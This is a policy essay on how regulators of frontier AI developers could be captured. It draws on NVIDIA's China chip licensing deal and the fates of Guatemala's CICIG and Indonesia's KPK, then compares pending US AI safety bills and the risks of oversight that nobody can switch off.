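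The rate came from bargaining. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) summarises testimony by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's former chief executive, which House committees released on 4 December. Huang said the administration had proposed 50%, he had suggested 15%, and he finally accepted 25%.

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The government's 25% share of that would be $600 million. The Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200 chips, which at an assumed $30,000 each would have sold for $17.4 billion and earned the government about $4.4 billion. That gap may be why BigGo Finance calls the actual sales minimal.

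Under this arrangement, an official who refused a licence would have cost the government tariff revenue. This was not bribery, because the money went to the public treasury and no official had to gain personally. Catching smugglers cost the government no revenue, since it collected no tariff on smuggled chips. The arrangement was therefore more likely to loosen licensing than to weaken the pursuit of smugglers, and a good record of arrests would not show whether the government was approving too many sales.

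It is unclear how much the money influenced policy. The US government tightened its export controls in mid-November, including those on foreign data centres that rent computing power to China. On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government earns nothing from these sales while the halt lasts, but it would have the same conflict of interest if the sales resumed on the same terms.

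The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict, since it both collected oil revenue and regulated safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department gave those jobs to separate bodies. Congress could likewise bar the officials who license chip exports from negotiating a price for the licences. The president would still be in charge of both the licensing and the revenue, so the separation would reduce the pressure on officials without removing its source.

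### Guatemala's international prosecutors

Guatemala brought in enforcement from abroad. After its civil war ended in 1996, networks of former officers, police and politicians had enough influence over the courts to avoid prosecution. The government agreed with the United Nations to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), which began work in 2007. The UN Secretary-General appointed its head and foreign governments paid for it, so Guatemalan officials could not replace its leader or cut its budget.

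CICIG could not prosecute anyone on its own. An earlier plan would have allowed that, but Guatemala's Constitutional Court objected. CICIG's investigators instead worked with a special unit of Guatemalan prosecutors and joined their cases in Guatemalan courts. This arrangement made CICIG dependent on the attorney general, but it also trained local prosecutors to handle cases against powerful people.

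In April 2015 CICIG and the prosecutors exposed a ring of customs officials who took bribes to reduce import duties. Wiretaps led them to the vice-president, Roxana Baldetti, and then to the president, Otto Pérez Molina. Crowds protested in the capital for months. Congress lifted the president's immunity, and he resigned in September. By the time it closed, CICIG had helped bring more than 100 cases and win about 400 convictions.

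The next president, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned as "neither corrupt nor a thief". In August 2017 CICIG and the attorney general asked Congress to lift his immunity so that he could be investigated over undeclared campaign money. Two days later Morales ordered CICIG's head, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion, but Congress left Morales's immunity in place. In 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew CICIG's mandate, and he barred Velásquez, who was abroad, from returning. The mandate ran out in September 2019.

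CICIG's mandate lasted two years at a time, so a president under investigation could end the investigation by letting the mandate expire. Pérez Molina had also been reluctant to renew it, but he gave in a week after the customs arrests, under pressure from the public and the United States. CICIG relied on foreign backing for protection from Guatemalan politics, which left it exposed to American politics. American support was weaker by 2018, when a US senator held up $6 million of CICIG's funding.

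In 2021 a new attorney general, appointed by Morales, dismissed the head of the special prosecution unit, who fled the country. Dozens of other prosecutors and judges also went into exile. But the customs case was already before the courts, which convicted Pérez Molina and Baldetti in 2022. A strict sceptic would not have predicted Pérez Molina's fall from the presidency, or his conviction three years after CICIG had closed.

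### Indonesia's commission before and after 2019

Indonesia set up its own commission, the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK), which started work at the end of 2003. It could tap phones without a court's permission and prosecute its own cases in a special court. It could not legally drop a case after formally naming a suspect, so suspects had less to gain by bribing investigators. In its first decade it won almost every case it took to trial. Those convicted included ministers, a chief justice of the Constitutional Court and the father-in-law of the sitting president's son.

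The police tried several times to stop Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission. In 2009 they arrested two of its leaders, but wiretaps played in the Constitutional Court suggested someone had fabricated the case, and public protests helped free them. In 2017 attackers threw acid in the face of Novel Baswedan, one of the commission's best-known investigators, and a court later convicted two police officers of the attack.

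The KPK survived these attacks, but parliament weakened it in less than two weeks in September 2019. A new law moved the KPK into the executive branch, turned its staff into civil servants and let it drop cases that took more than two years. The law also required the KPK to get permission for wiretaps and searches from a new supervisory board, and the president chose the first board. The Constitutional Court removed the permission requirement in 2021 but left most of the law in place. That year the KPK dismissed more than 50 employees, including Baswedan, after they failed a civil-service test with questions about their political and personal views.

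The KPK carried out 30 sting operations in 2018 and seven in 2020. The pandemic probably explains some of the fall. The KPK still arrested two cabinet ministers in late 2020, so the law did not stop it from pursuing senior officials.

| | CICIG | KPK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose its leaders | The UN Secretary-General | Parliament, from the president's list |
| Who paid for it | Foreign governments | The Indonesian state |
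| Who took cases to court | Guatemalan prosecutors, with CICIG's help | The KPK |
| Who could disable it | The president, by not renewing its mandate | Parliament, by passing an ordinary law |

Both commissions succeeded while they could take a case to court without the consent of the people under investigation. Their opponents then disabled them openly and mostly by legal means, without having to bribe the investigators. Higher pay or better backchecks would not have prevented this. A permanent mandate might have saved CICIG. The KPK needed protection in the constitution, or at least a rule preventing parliament from changing the agency's powers so quickly.

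### Remedies that need no willing official

Permits that expire unless renewed can keep an agency from protecting a model by doing nothing. If a developer had to renew its permission to run a model every year, the agency's inaction would stop the model. With CICIG, inaction ended the investigation instead. A captured official could still sign the renewal, and a legislature could extend every permit at once. Requiring a second signature from someone outside the government would block the official but not the legislature.

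Private lawsuits let victims act without an official's approval, and a company would find it hard to influence every court where they might sue. The legislature is again the main obstacle. In 2008 Congress ended dozens of pending lawsuits by giving American telephone companies immunity for helping with warrantless surveillance. Victims also need evidence, and they usually can't sue until the harm has happened.

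Insurers can withdraw cover, but this stops a developer only if the law requires insurance, and a government could provide that insurance instead. A developer as large as Anthropic could also pay for many losses itself. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

A supplier can refuse to sell chips on a suspicion that would not convince a court. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. But the supplier loses a sale each time it refuses, and its managers may have other conflicts, such as a personal relationship with someone under investigation for smuggling its chips.

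Other countries could withhold supplies too. Taiwan and the Netherlands could, in principle, use their hold on chipmaking to stop supplying an American developer that Washington was protecting. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts, so Washington could put heavy pressure on both. Even if they refused to supply the developer, it would keep all the chips it already had.

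Overlapping jurisdictions have a better record. In 2016 the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht pleaded guilty in a New York court to a scheme that paid about $788 million in bribes in twelve countries, including Guatemala. The officials who took the bribes had no power to stop an American prosecutor. But the American government can stop its own prosecutors, and in February 2025 President Trump paused new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law they had used against Odebrecht.

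The European Commission can fine an American AI developer that sells in Europe even if American officials object. But the developer could leave the European market, or the US government could threaten tariffs until the Commission gave way. American states are harder for a developer to avoid. A November report commissioned by California's governor recommends giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and to limit how far AI systems develop their own successors. Congress could still override California's laws.

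### Three bills and one department

Congress had three major frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act in November, and three House members had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

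| Bill | Who tests the models | How it could stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | One approval decides whether a model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release | Most measures would start after 18 months |

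All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also licensed the chip sales to China. A president who wanted to protect an AI company could pressure one Secretary to approve its models, ignore its violations and license its suppliers' exports. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the same government, although they would not depend on developers for their pay. Private verifiers would be more independent of the president but have closer ties to the companies they check. A bill could use both and require each to publish its own conclusion.

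Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on one person. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an Under Secretary who would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official. The bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions, as *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the regulator could not extend the law to a dangerous model that fell below the threshold because training had become cheaper.

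A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, the only federal official who could then restrict the model on those grounds. The developer could challenge a restriction in court, but the summary describes no similar way for the verifier to challenge the Secretary's refusal to impose one. An earlier draft depended less on the Secretary. According to the Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, it let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous.

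The July bill's emergency orders would also expire, after 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one. Keeping a dangerous model switched off for two years would take a provisional order and eight consecutive final orders. If lobbying had a 5% chance of preventing each of the eight, the restriction would have about a 66% chance of lasting that long. Expiry protects developers from indefinite emergency restrictions, but it also lets a captured Secretary end the restriction on a dangerous model by doing nothing. Letting an independent court extend an order would reduce that risk.

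State attorneys general would have been a useful backup. The July version let them opt in to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If five states each had an independent 40% chance of pursuing a violation that the federal government ignored, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. But their information would come largely from the developer's own reports and the redacted audit, so all five could miss a violation because of one misleading audit.

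That version would also have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier developers. The November revision dropped this, and none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had asked the Senate for the same approach in September. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

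Keeping state laws might mean that a developer has to pay for several similar audits and face conflicting demands from different states. States could reduce the duplication by accepting the same tests while each kept its own power to punish. They should not all have to accept the same auditor's conclusion, because a developer would then need to win over only that auditor. Congress could also pass a bill that leaves state laws in place now and override them later, much as Indonesia's parliament rewrote the KPK's powers.

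The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors could be in place long before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. But a president can usually drop a White House policy without asking Congress.

### The danger of oversight that nobody can switch off

Measures that stop a captured official from ending oversight can also stop an honest one from correcting a mistake. The KPK had this problem because it could not drop cases. It named Richard Joost Lino, the former head of a state port company, as a suspect in 2015 but did not detain him until 2021. A court eventually convicted him, but an innocent person could have spent those years under suspicion too. Independence from the government also does not guarantee that a commission is right. CICIG helped bring a fraud case against Morales's brother and son, whom a court acquitted in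 2019.

Technical rules can be wrong as well. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier can prove that a developer stayed under a compute limit, someone still has to work out whether the limit makes anyone safer. If the limit turned out to be useless, a monitoring system that nobody could switch off would keep enforcing it.

Oversight can also give too much power to whoever runs it. Officials who can inspect every leading model and block its release could steal secrets, favour one developer or punish a critic. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A corrupt government could set a strict limit for one company and a loose one for its rival. Hashim and colleagues support strong action on AI but call the current executive branch "capricious" and doubt that it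 would act responsibly.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they recommend four guardrails:

- Verifiers should use methods that keep models, data and code confidential. This makes spying harder, but it does not stop an official from shutting down a company without having seen its secrets.
- The rules should cover only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips used for several months. Most universities and small companies would be exempt, at least until cheaper training leads governments to lower the threshold.
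- Engineers should carefully vet network taps and sensors and limit what they can do. A device that can only record traffic cannot switch anything off.
- Several parties should have to approve any enforcement action that uses the monitoring equipment. As with other shared vetoes, a captured party could protect a violator.

The guardrails protect well against spying and partly against political abuse. They do much less about mistaken rules, because a confidential, narrow and jointly controlled system can still enforce a bad limit. The designers also need a way to change the rules without letting officials quietly stop enforcing them.

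A law could bar all officials from suspending inspections or withholding their results, while allowing the legislature to change the limits after six months' public notice. Indonesia's parliament took less than two weeks to weaken the KPK, the country's anti-corruption agency, and a six-month wait would have given protesters, courts and voters more time to respond. The waiting period would have to be in a constitution or a treaty, because a legislature can usually repeal a delay created by ordinary law. If a rule was causing serious harm, an independent court could suspend it for 30 days at a time and publish its reasons, while inspectors continued to collect the records.
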